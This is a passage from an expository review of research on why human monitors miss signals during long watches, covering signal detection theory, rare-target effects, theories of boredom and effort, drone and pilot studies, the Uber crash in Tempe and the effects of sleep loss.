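Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these explains the decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the subject, begins with two papers from that year. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became stricter and that their sensitivity did not change. But hits had not fallen in their experiment, so they had no decrement to explain. They tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. Observers answered after every flash and said whether they were sure, and d′ again showed no sign of falling.

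Jane Mackworth and Taylor, by contrast, found that d′ fell as the watch went on. Their observers watched a smoothly sweeping clock hand for brief pauses. A stricter criterion can't explain the fall, because d′ also fell in a forced-choice version of the test, in which observers had to pick out where the signal was and couldn't decline to report one.

Other researchers then found more evidence for both conclusions, which suggested that the answer depended on the task. Jane Mackworth herself found that when people watched a series of flashes for an occasional brighter one, d′ fell if the flashes came quickly and held steady if they came slowly. Researchers call this speed the event rate, which is the number of signals and non-signals per minute.

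Raja Parasuraman argued that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In an experiment he published in 1979, people listened to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, so they could judge each sound on its own. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual. Sensitivity fell only in the people who listened for louder tones at the fast rate. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, so people became more cautious whatever the task.

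An earlier study by Baddeley and Colquhoun fits this account. Their observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds, a fast rate, and had to report any row with one disc larger than the rest. They could compare the discs side by side without relying on memory, and their sensitivity did not fall.

By the mid-1990s, the evidence seemed to show that sensitivity falls during a watch in many more kinds of task than Parasuraman had thought. Judi See and her colleagues reached this conclusion after combining 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, which covered 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average result was 0.73 and the median was 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions.

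In their results, the effect of event rate depended on the type of task. For tasks like the louder tones, the predicted fall grew from almost nothing at 5 events a minute to about 1.0 at 60. It also grew, to about 0.5, when people compared letters or digits that were in view together. The predicted fall got slightly smaller as events came faster in the other two combinations, where people compared physical features side by side or compared symbols with a remembered standard.

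Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of this lost sensitivity was measurement error. Observers in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms. If they make almost none at the start, they can't make noticeably fewer later, so a stricter criterion noticeably reduces only their hits, which looks exactly like a loss of sensitivity.

Suppose an observer begins with 85 per cent hits and one false alarm per 1,000 non-signals. If only her criterion changes and her hits drop to 70 per cent, her false alarms drop to about one in 6,000. With 400 non-signals in a block before the change and 400 in a block after it, she will probably make no false alarms in either block. A researcher who therefore enters the same false-alarm rate for both blocks will calculate that d′ has fallen by about 0.5, although it hasn't changed.

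To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words and report any four-legged animal. For one group, they mixed in some animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they scored all the responses together, but it did not fall when they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals. People still became more cautious in that comparison.

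Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that Thomson and colleagues' argument had theoretical, methodological and procedural problems. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with Fraulini and colleagues that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the literature, but it also reports a result that supports Thomson's argument. In a large study by Luna and colleagues (2021), sensitivity appeared to fall only among people whose false alarms were close to zero from the start.

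This is a serious problem for the 1995 meta-analysis, because averaging 138 conditions cannot remove an error that many of them share. It is less of a problem for the early experiments, because most of Mackworth and Taylor's conditions produced plenty of false alarms, and their forced-choice result doesn't depend on false alarms. So it is reasonable to believe that sensitivity falls in some fast, demanding tasks, and to doubt that it falls in most.

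The newest studies suggest that detection falls because attention lapses, as Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963. To measure lapses, researchers vary the strength of the signals and plot how often people detect each strength. If an observer has become stricter about what she reports as a signal, she needs stronger signals and the curve moves sideways. If her sensitivity has fallen, the curve becomes less steep. If she sometimes isn't attending, she misses some of even the strongest signals, and the top of the curve drops.

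McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method and found all three changes. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to the data from Luna's study, the evidence for a loss of sensitivity disappeared and evidence for lapses appeared. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, later work with the method found that only caution and lapses reliably predict the decrement.

These methods require more frequent reports, or more false alarms, than a real watch produces. Harry Jerison objected that changing the task to get more false alarms may remove what made it a test of vigilance. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, refused to use signal detection measures for similar reasons. At the plant, an operator might make no false alarms in a year, so nobody could calculate her d′ from her ordinary work.

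### Rare targets

People also miss more signals when signals are rare, even without a long watch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a task loosely modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

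Expertise does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer, and 50 that did not, into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. A test session also differs from clinical work because the readers know that somebody is checking their answers. But the difference is similar in direction and size to the one found in the laboratory.

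Much of this effect seems to come from changes in the observer's criterion. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment, the share of rows with an odd disc ranged from 2 to 36 per cent, and people made more hits and more false alarms as it rose. It is sensible to report fewer doubtful shapes when targets are rare, because each one is less likely to be a real target. This caution prevents many false alarms, but it is dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. People also carry their expectations from one session to the next. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals went on detecting more of them after the signals became rare.

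So the more reliable the automation is, the harder its failures are to notice. The earlier calculation assumed that the operator would still rescue half of the failures after they became rarer. If she notices fewer and rescues only a quarter, the limit on the accidents she can cause falls from about one night in 20,000 to one in 40,000.

### Does the laboratory create the decrement?

The psychologist Peter Hancock argued in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that researchers produce the vigilance decrement themselves. He called it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters make people stare at a dull display that they have no reason of their own to watch, and mistake the result for a natural limit of human attention.

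Some laboratory habits seem to make the decrement larger. Teichner complained that researchers usually gave people a short practice with far more signals than they would see in the test. People who have just seen many signals will expect many more, and will probably become stricter about reporting them as they find out how few there are. Craig compared 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. But it can't fully account for the decrement. Broadbent points out that both Mackworth and Bakan found a fresh decrement when they retested the same people a few days later, when those people should have known what to expect.

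More complicated tasks also give Hancock some support. When Jack Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, the watchers' performance declined little or not at all. Real control rooms are more like these tasks than like a single pointer on a blank clock face. But the people in these experiments missed many signals throughout, so they were not good monitors. And when Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance began to fall from the first signal.

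The best evidence against Hancock comes from the operators whose failures started the research. After Mackworth reported his results, the Royal Air Force sorted its records of submarine detections by how long the operator had been on watch. Detections dropped similarly fast as the watch went on. The comparison assumes that submarines were as common late in a watch as early in one, and the records could not show how many the operators missed. Still, these operators were doing a real wartime job that no psychologist had designed.

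*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* links failures of attention to rail and aviation accidents, medical errors and missed threats at security checkpoints. These cases show that people miss things at work, but not that they miss more as a watch goes on.

Laboratory tests may also hide some of the decrement because their signals come much more often than those on a real watch. A person at Mackworth's clock saw about 24 signals an hour, while sentries, according to See, commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant. In an experiment that Broadbent describes, Bowen repeated a faint spot of light on a screen until the observer reported it. Observers generally took no longer to report it late in the session, but they did when there was only one signal an hour, the condition closest to real sentry duty.

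Melrose and colleagues found in 2019 that jumping spiders, like people, detect fewer targets as a session goes on. In about twelve minutes, the spiders' detection rate fell from roughly 57 to 40 per cent, while the rate for people in the same study fell from about 80 to 70 per cent. The spiders were also tested in a laboratory, but resentment of the experimenter's instructions presumably did not cause their decline.

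Hancock may still be right about where the blame belongs. If dull, imposed watching causes the decrement, an employer who designs a job around it causes the decrement too. Employers would then have reason to redesign the job, but they couldn't expect monitoring to improve until they did.

### How reliable is the half-hour rule?

Mackworth's result has become a rule of thumb that people can watch well for about half an hour. According to See, the decline in detection is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, which gives the rule some support, but at least half of the decline happens in the first 15. A manager would therefore be wrong to take the rule to mean that performance holds steady for half an hour and then drops.

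The figure also depends partly on how researchers counted. They need several signals to calculate a detection rate, and signals are rare, so they usually averaged results over 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Teichner noted that this hides the steepest part of the curve. Mackworth compared one half-hour with the next, so he could not have seen a fall that was over in ten minutes.

Teichner tried to fit a single curve to 37 studies, but the type of signal mattered too much. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Losses were larger for moving signals, such as a jumping pointer, and he attributed this to tired eyes. He also found that the results depended heavily on how many signals people could detect before the watch began, which most researchers had not measured properly.

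With a harder task, detection can start to decline almost at once. In a task that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe, people watch a series of pictures, most shown for 0.8 seconds and about a tenth for 1.12 seconds. They have to report the longer ones, and they get worse at it within three minutes. By contrast, Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could detect the signals automatically, and their performance then held steady for the whole session. In Rasmussen's terms, these people had turned detection into a skill. An operator can do this only for signals she has seen many times.

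The decline also varies from person to person. On Mackworth's clock, people who made few mistakes at the start declined little, while those who made many got even worse. In 1952, researchers gave the clock test to people on consecutive nights without sleep. Sleep loss usually makes detection worse, but one participant, Brian Shackel, went for days without sleep and his results never declined.

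## Why attention drifts: mental effort, boredom and mind-wandering

People get worse at detecting signals during a watch, and psychologists disagree about why. Watching may exhaust people, bore them, or come to seem less worthwhile than thinking about something else. The cause matters to a plant manager because extra work might help a bored night operator but make an exhausted one perform worse.

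### Does watching use something up?

According to resource depletion theory, watching is hard work even when the watcher looks idle. To spot a double jump on Mackworth's clock, a person has to hold the normal jump in memory, compare each new jump with it and decide whether to respond, thousands of times without a pause. The theory is that this work uses up a limited mental resource faster than it can recover, and that people miss more signals as the resource runs low.

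If that is right, rest should restore performance, and switching tasks should help only as far as the new task spares the resource. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested this on 266 students. A small oval flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and the students had to press a key when it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre instead of the usual 20. After nearly two minutes, one group rested while a countdown showed the time left in the break. Another group looked for the letter O among Ds and backwards Ds, and the others carried on with the ovals. Just under two minutes later, everyone did a final block of ovals.

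The table gives each group's sensitivity before and after the interruption, measured as A′, which is related to d′ and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The last column shows how much each group's correct responses slowed.

| During the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Letter task | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
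| More ovals | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Rest was clearly best. People who did the letter task slowed down less than those who carried on, as the theory predicts, but their sensitivity fell by practically the same amount.

A second experiment, with 521 students, added a memory task for letters and another for positions. Only 2 of the 120 possible rankings of the five conditions would fit the theory. Performance was again best after rest and worst without a break, and it varied after the other tasks. Helton and Russell conclude that repeated use of particular mental resources causes the decrement.

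Rest also relieves monotony, so boredom could explain the same result. Helton and Russell argue that there is no reason to think a countdown is less monotonous than a memory task. That is fair, but their students worked for only a few minutes, and what tired them may not be what affects an operator over a whole night.

Motivation is a bigger problem for the theory, because the hope of a reward shouldn't restore a resource that has run out. Yet *Models of sustained attention* (Esterman and Rothlein, 2019) reports that when people knew they might earn a reward, their performance no longer declined and their attention lapsed less often. Mackworth's telephone call, which restored detection for half an hour, poses the same problem. However, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites a study in which rewards improved performance only briefly.

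Defenders of the resource theory can answer that people hold some of the resource in reserve. Christie and Schrater proposed in 2015 that active brain cells run short of glucose during a long task, and that the brain can draw on stored glycogen when the reward seems worth it. This would explain short recoveries, but researchers have not yet shown that either fuel helps cause the decrement. Until someone can measure the resource directly, the theory will be difficult to refute, because it assumes that people can save, use and replenish the resource.

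### Withdrawal from a dull task

Easier watches sometimes produce larger decrements, the opposite of what depletion theory predicts. Underload theories attribute this to monotony. Ian Robertson and his colleagues argued in 1997 that repetition lets people respond automatically, so they stop attending to what they are doing, a view known as the mindlessness theory. Other psychologists add that people's attention turns to private thoughts. The night operator reads the valve position at the start of her shift, but a few hours later she looks at it without taking it in while she plans her weekend.

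On this view, a more demanding task should hold attention better, and several experiments support this prediction. People did better when researchers made a task more varied or engaging, and Ariga and Lleras found that people who had only a dull task did worse than people who also had a second task. People also report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on.

But other researchers have made the watching task harder and found that performance declined more steeply. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall point out that mindlessness theory doesn't easily explain why people also get worse at complex, engaging tasks, which they can't do automatically.

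Part of the conflict may come from treating all mind-wandering as one thing. According to Esterman and Rothlein, people's minds wander less often on purpose and more often by accident as a task gets harder, although not every study agrees. Someone on an easy watch may decide it is safe to daydream, while someone on a hard one drifts off despite trying to concentrate. A researcher who measures only total mind-wandering could miss both changes.

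### Active and passive fatigue

Some researchers accept both sets of results and put them on a single scale of mental load. Too much load causes active fatigue and too little causes passive fatigue, and either can affect a person who has slept well. People perform best at a load somewhere in between, so a graph of performance against load looks like an upside-down U. This curve is usually named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who published it in 1908. Luna and colleagues found in 2022 that performance declined at low and high mental load but held steady at an intermediate load. Later studies have not always repeated that result.

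The two ends of the curve seem to involve different bodily states. Pupils generally widen as arousal rises. In experiments by Nash Unsworth and his colleagues, people's pupils were relatively small just before they reported mind-wandering and relatively large just before they reported distraction by something around them. They responded slowly in both cases, so a supervisor who sees only slow responses can't tell whether an operator is drowsy or overstimulated.

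The curve also has a weakness as an explanation, because a researcher who already knows how people performed can call almost any task too easy or too hard. A study tests the idea only if the researcher states beforehand what level of load should produce the best performance.

### Weaker control over a constant supply

In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined two theories of mind-wandering. They kept the idea that attention is a limited resource but dropped the assumption that it runs out. On their account, the mind wanders by default, and a person needs executive control, the ability to direct her own thinking, to stay on a task. Her total supply of attention remains constant, but over time she exerts less control and more of it goes to her own thoughts.

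Suppose the night operator has 100 units of attention and needs 60 to watch her screens properly. Early in the shift she gives the screens 80 and her own thoughts 20. Two hours later she gives each of them 50. Her total is unchanged, but the screens now get too little. If they needed only 30, the same drift would do no visible harm. This could explain how people daydream through easy tasks without making many mistakes, and why performance on harder tasks suffers sooner.

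The theory predicts that control should weaken along with detection. Luna and colleagues found some support for this in 2022, but few studies have tested it. Brain imaging gives indirect support. Esterman and Rothlein found that people responded less steadily when activity in a brain network for directing attention was more closely linked to activity in one involved in mind-wandering. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish which causes which.

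If nothing is running out, something else must explain why control weakens. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people learn how unlikely a target is and adopt less effortful ways of watching. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* calls this part of the theory somewhat abstract. Sharpe and Tyndall say that control itself becomes fatigued, but this is another form of depletion, and it leaves unexplained what is depleted.

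### The cost of doing nothing else

Robert Kurzban and his colleagues offered a different reason in 2013. A person can use her working memory for only a few things at once, so while she watches the cooling screen, she can't use it to plan, remember or chat. In their opportunity-cost model, the mind keeps comparing the value of the present task with that of the best alternative. The feeling of effort reflects this comparison, not any wearing out of mental capacity, and it grows as the alternative becomes relatively more attractive.

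This model easily explains the effect of rewards, because a prize makes watching worth more. It also predicts that watching will feel harder with an interesting phone on the desk. But the rise in effort over time needs further explanation, since the phone may be no more interesting at four in the morning than it was at two. *The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs* proposes a formal account in which the brain tracks these costs over time, and fatigue and boredom are feelings that reflect the value of competing options.

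Well-motivated people still lapse, even lifeguards, who have about as good a reason to watch as anyone could. Sharpe and Tyndall cite studies in which trained lifeguards became notably worse within ten minutes at detecting drowning, regardless of experience. Defenders of the model can reply that the weighing is unconscious and need not match what a person sincerely thinks is important. But without a separate measure of what the unconscious mind values, they could explain any lapse by saying that something else must have been worth more.

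### Computational models

Several recent papers try to make these theories precise enough to be proven wrong. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement (2025)* describes depletion theory, the most popular account, as qualitative and vague at best.

*Attention when you need (2025)* treats attention as an action that takes effort, and examines when an ideal decision-maker would make that effort. On this view, inattention that looks like a failure can be the best choice available. Suppose that a careful look at the cooling screen takes the night operator 1 unit of effort, and that missing a failure does harm equivalent to 1,000 units. If a look has a 1 in 500 chance of catching a failure that she would otherwise miss, it prevents 2 units of harm on average and is worth the effort. If the plant becomes ten times more reliable, the same look prevents only 0.2 units and is no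 longer worthwhile. The result depends on whose effort and harm are counted, because the operator makes all the effort of looking, while the plant's neighbours would suffer much of the harm from an explosion.

Other researchers have fitted models to the mistakes people make. *Computational underpinnings of cognitive effortful performance in short timescales* reports four experiments in which about 200 people in all completed blocks of 50 or 200 trials. They gave fewer correct answers per second as they went on, even when they worked only very briefly. In the fitted model, the decline came from people devoting less and less of their mental resources to the task. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* attributes falling detection to caution and lapses, as earlier studies did, and also to a change in how people guessed when they weren't paying attention.

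Both results count against the simplest form of depletion theory, under which sensitivity should fall even while people attend. They don't settle the matter, because a person who withholds attention could give much the same answers as one who has less to give. *A Structural Model of Attentional Effort Dynamics (2025)* addresses a related problem by proposing a way to estimate how a person's effort during a watch changes with what she infers about her situation.

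Of these theories, weakening control and rising opportunity cost together seem to fit the evidence best. The first describes what changes during a watch, and the second gives a reason for it. Neither explains very well why some demanding tasks cause a decline within minutes, which is what depletion theory explains best.

### A four-hour mission with little to do

Drone crews do much slower work than the people in most of these experiments. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, quote a pilot of the Predator, a US military drone, who called 90 per cent of the job "sheer boredom" and described watching a house for 12 hours until someone walked out. Joel Warm, a leading depletion theorist, and his colleagues found a vigilance decrement in simulated drone work. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) reports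 that Warm's group expects automation to make the decrement more likely, however well engineers design the display, because automation moves people from controlling to monitoring.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Missy Cummings and her students designed an experiment to study this kind of boredom. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes four-hour sessions in which each participant supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles. The vehicles searched a map, tracked what they found and destroyed hostile targets if the participant approved. They moved so slowly that crossing the map took almost an hour. There were only four targets, and the software hid all but one at the start and released another each hour. It prompted participants to decide on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

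Hart tested 39 people, aged 19 to 32, and obtained complete data from 30. Participants sat in groups of three in a mock control room. They had snacks, magazines, their own phones and books, and a second screen with internet access. The best performer could win a $250 gift card.

The mission required them to act for less than 2 per cent of the time. Video recordings showed that they spent 44 per cent of the session distracted, meaning they weren't attending to the mission screen at all. They spent another 22 per cent looking at it while doing something else, such as eating, and only 34 per cent giving it their undivided attention. Undivided attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off.

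People also made work for themselves by ordering extra searches and requesting unnecessary new plans. They were busy for about 11 per cent of the session on average, whether the software prompted them every 10 minutes or every 30. Those who were busier found and destroyed targets more successfully, but the software did worse at tracking targets when people interfered. Tracking fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each additional percentage point of time that a participant was busy. Bored overseers may therefore do harm by interfering as well as by missing things.

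### Can distraction keep people alert?

In Hart's experiment, people who gave the mission more undivided attention tended to score higher, though the correlation of 0.37 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hart had no comparison group without distractions, so she couldn't measure how phones and conversations affected scores. MIT News reported that operators were less bored and performed better with a little distraction, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

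Some distracted participants still performed very well. Hart ranked participants by how quickly they found and destroyed targets, and the table shows how the top eight spent their time.

| Rank | Undivided attention | Divided attention | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
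| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

The winner was a 19-year-old student who said almost nothing and kept watching the mission. One of the others in her silent room slept for nearly half an hour. The runner-up spent about two hours in a heated political argument, but he turned back to his screen roughly 42 times an hour. The woman he mainly argued with also looked away whenever he did, but she turned to a project on her laptop and did not finish among the best.

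Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. The runner-up scored only about 1 per cent below the winner despite his distraction. His case is suggestive, but Hart noticed his strategy after she knew his score, and with so few targets in four hours, a lucky glance could make a large difference. It is also uncertain how much of the time he was distracted. The figure is 37 per cent in Hart's table and almost a third in the 2013 paper. Mkrtchyan and colleagues give 45 per cent, apparently because they swapped the figures for his distracted time and his undivided attention.

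Mkrtchyan and colleagues then tried to induce the runner-up's habit. Nine students each did two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that prompted them to look at the mission in a varying rhythm. The chimes didn't improve scores overall, and some participants found them confusing. The students were distracted only 12 per cent of the time, so most had little need of a prompt. The most distracted student seemed to follow the rhythm. He scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them, but his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first. One person's results aren't enough to tell whether the chimes helped him.

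The group was also rather unusual, with an average score of 7.8 out of 28 on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom, compared with about 10.5 for Americans in general. But the best and worst performers had the same score, so using the questionnaire to choose operators might not help.

The harm from looking away depends on how much warning a failure gives. If an operator looks away for up to G seconds at a time and then needs R seconds to understand the problem and act, she can reliably catch a failure only if it gives more than G + R seconds of warning. The runner-up looked back about every minute and a half, while his vehicles moved slowly across a map for hours. The night operator's valve takes an hour to open, so she could read a magazine between regular checks with very little harm, provided she recognises the drift when she looks.

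The proviso about regular checks matters. In October 2009, the two pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 became absorbed in their laptops and flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis, their destination. The distraction may well have kept them awake, but they didn't return to checking their instruments. The runner-up was just as absorbed in politics, but his habit of turning round to check protected him.

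Cummings later reviewed the wider research with Fei Gao and Kristopher Thornburg in *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016). They warn that automation may be making work more tedious by removing people from direct contact with the systems they run, and they set out a framework for studying boredom in supervisory control. *Boredom makes me nervous* cites their review for the point that people look for other activities to stay alert during boring tasks. The vehicle experiments leave open whether those activities help people do the original task.

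### What pilots think about

Hart's cameras recorded only where people looked, so a participant who stared at the mission while thinking about something else counted as fully attentive. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler (2013) looked for this kind of distraction by asking pilots directly.

Eighteen experienced pilots flew an arrival at New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they used the automation as they normally would, and researchers asked them from time to time what they were thinking about. Their thoughts could concern the task at hand, broader aspects of the flight such as planning ahead, or something else. At the lower of two levels of automation, the computer worked out where the aircraft should go and the pilot steered by hand.

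The higher level of automation did not lead to more unrelated thoughts. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?*, pilots instead thought more about the overall flight, which is what designers hope for when they free people from manual work. But their minds were more likely to wander when the flight was going smoothly and the automation required no further input. The study is small and relies on what pilots told researchers from NASA and a university. Pilots may have been reluctant to admit daydreaming to them, in which case their minds wandered more often than they reported.

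In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) found that conscientious pilots missed things because other duties interrupted their monitoring. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered a great deal. They often waited to daydream until it would do little harm to their monitoring, but they missed things when no such moment came and their minds wandered anyway.

UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* gives the pessimistic conclusion that people may be inherently bad at watching computers work, and that neither selection nor training is likely to change that. The first claim has plenty of support, but the second goes beyond the study's evidence, since the study didn't compare ways of selecting or training people, and Hart's participants varied widely at the same dull job.

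### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

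The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She was on her second lap of a set test route, and the computer had been driving for 19 minutes. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. According to the Board, her phone was streaming a television show, and it distracted her throughout the trip. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

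The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. By then neither the computer nor Vasquez could prevent the crash.

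In terms of the earlier formula, Vasquez's last look away took up nearly all the available warning time. Hart's runner-up could neglect his screen for a minute at a time, but a driver travelling at about 40 miles an hour can't safely look away for five seconds. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

The Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Boredom would also explain her behaviour, and nobody can tell from a video of her glances how much each contributed. Gradual exhaustion is a poorer explanation, because she was distracted throughout the trip. The opportunity-cost model fits well, because the route was familiar and uneventful and her phone was entertaining, though a single crash can't confirm it.

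Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. Its test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to monitor the system and take notes. In autumn 2017 the company removed the second person and gave both jobs to the first. It also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, so Vasquez was the main safeguard against a software failure. A camera in the car pointed at her, but managers rarely checked such recordings. The Board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted Arizona's transport department for weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

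Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

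## Sleep loss, night work and long shifts

Sleep loss makes people stop responding for moments at a time, especially in the hours before dawn. A night operator at four in the morning would therefore have trouble watching her screens however interesting they were. A more interesting job can hide the effect for a while, but only sleep removes it.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Two processes largely determine how alert a person is. Sleep pressure rises while she is awake and falls while she sleeps. The body clock, a group of cells in the brain, follows a cycle of about 24 hours whether or not she has slept. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe the clock as a push towards wakefulness that is strongest in the early evening and weakest in the early morning. Subtracting this push from the sleep pressure gives a rough measure of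 how impaired she will be.

During the day, sleep pressure and the body clock's push toward wakefulness rise together and nearly cancel out, so a person who woke at seven is about as alert at six in the evening as she was at noon. At night the push fades while the pressure keeps rising. An operator who got up at noon has been awake for 16 hours by four in the morning, and her body clock is doing almost nothing to keep her alert. By ten she has been awake even longer, yet she may feel better because the push is returning.

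The body clock adjusts slowly to a new schedule. After a long flight it can take several days, and until then people sleep badly and clear less of their sleep pressure. The operator has a similar problem when she goes to bed at nine in the morning. If she returns to normal hours on her days off, her body clock may never adjust.

To separate the two processes, researchers had people live for three weeks on a "day" of nearly 43 hours, with 10 hours for sleep in each, equivalent to 5.6 hours in every 24. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* gives their average reaction times. At the best combination of time awake and body clock, they took 297 milliseconds, about the same as the 306 of a better-rested group. At the worst combination, they took 2,614 milliseconds and the better-rested group took 571. Some extremely slow responses inflate the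 2,614 figure, but the pattern is still worrying for night shifts, because a person with a large sleep debt can seem fit at the start of a shift and be barely responsive by the end.

### The psychomotor vigilance test

These reaction times come from the psychomotor vigilance test, the standard laboratory measure of sleepiness. A person repeatedly waits for a signal and responds as soon as it appears, usually for ten minutes. Researchers count lapses, which are responses that take half a second or longer. Practice doesn't noticeably improve scores, so researchers can repeat the test every two hours for days.

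Every signal in this test is obvious and requires a response, so a lapse is a fairly direct sign that the person wasn't ready to respond. A miss on Mackworth's clock could also happen because the person was cautious about reporting a signal they weren't sure of.

Half-second lapses matter because they reveal a more general instability in alertness, even when the delay itself is unimportant, as when a cooling valve takes an hour to open. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a 2026 review, describes how alertness in sleep-deprived people fluctuates from moment to moment, sometimes as far as "microsleeps". A supervisor who asks a tired operator a question may therefore catch her at a good moment and conclude that she is fine.

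Sleep loss also adds to the decline within a single watch. Van Dongen and Dinges report that sleep-deprived people have far more than twice as many lapses in a 20-minute test as in a 10-minute one. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* (2026) found a similar effect in people with ordinary, moderate sleep debt. Long mental work combined with the debt they had built up over the week produced more failures of attention, but had little effect on their ability to hold back a wrong response.

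### Two weeks of short nights

Few operators miss whole nights of sleep, but many sleep too little for weeks. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues studied this in 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (2003). They randomly assigned some to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, and kept others awake for three nights in a row. Lapses hardly increased with eight hours in bed, but increased day after day with six hours and fastest with four.

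The paper's summary compares the effect of sleeping six hours or less a night with that of "up to 2 nights" without sleep, and people often quote this as the effect of six hours. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a scheduling company's review of the detailed results, points out that only the four-hour group reached the level of two missed nights, while the six-hour group reached the level of one.

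A simple model of sleep pressure predicts that people who sleep too little will get worse for a few days and then level off. Suppose, for illustration, that pressure rises by one unit for each hour awake and halves with every three hours of sleep. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night goes to bed with about 19 units. If she cuts her sleep to four hours, her pressure at successive bedtimes rises to 27.5, 30.9 and 32.3, then levels off at about 33, because pressure falls faster during sleep when it is higher. On this model, she should perform about as badly after one week as after two.

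Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses instead tracked the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. If all time in bed counts as sleep, 14 six-hour nights add up to about 30 excess hours, and 14 four-hour nights to about 58. Someone who misses one night of sleep has about 24 excess hours by the next bedtime, and someone who misses two has about 48. These totals roughly match the comparison with missed nights.

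Another experiment from the same year had different results. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week. The three-hour group's performance got steadily worse. According to Soon, the five-hour and seven-hour groups slowed at first, then seemed to settle at a lower level, and three nights of eight hours did not bring them back to normal.

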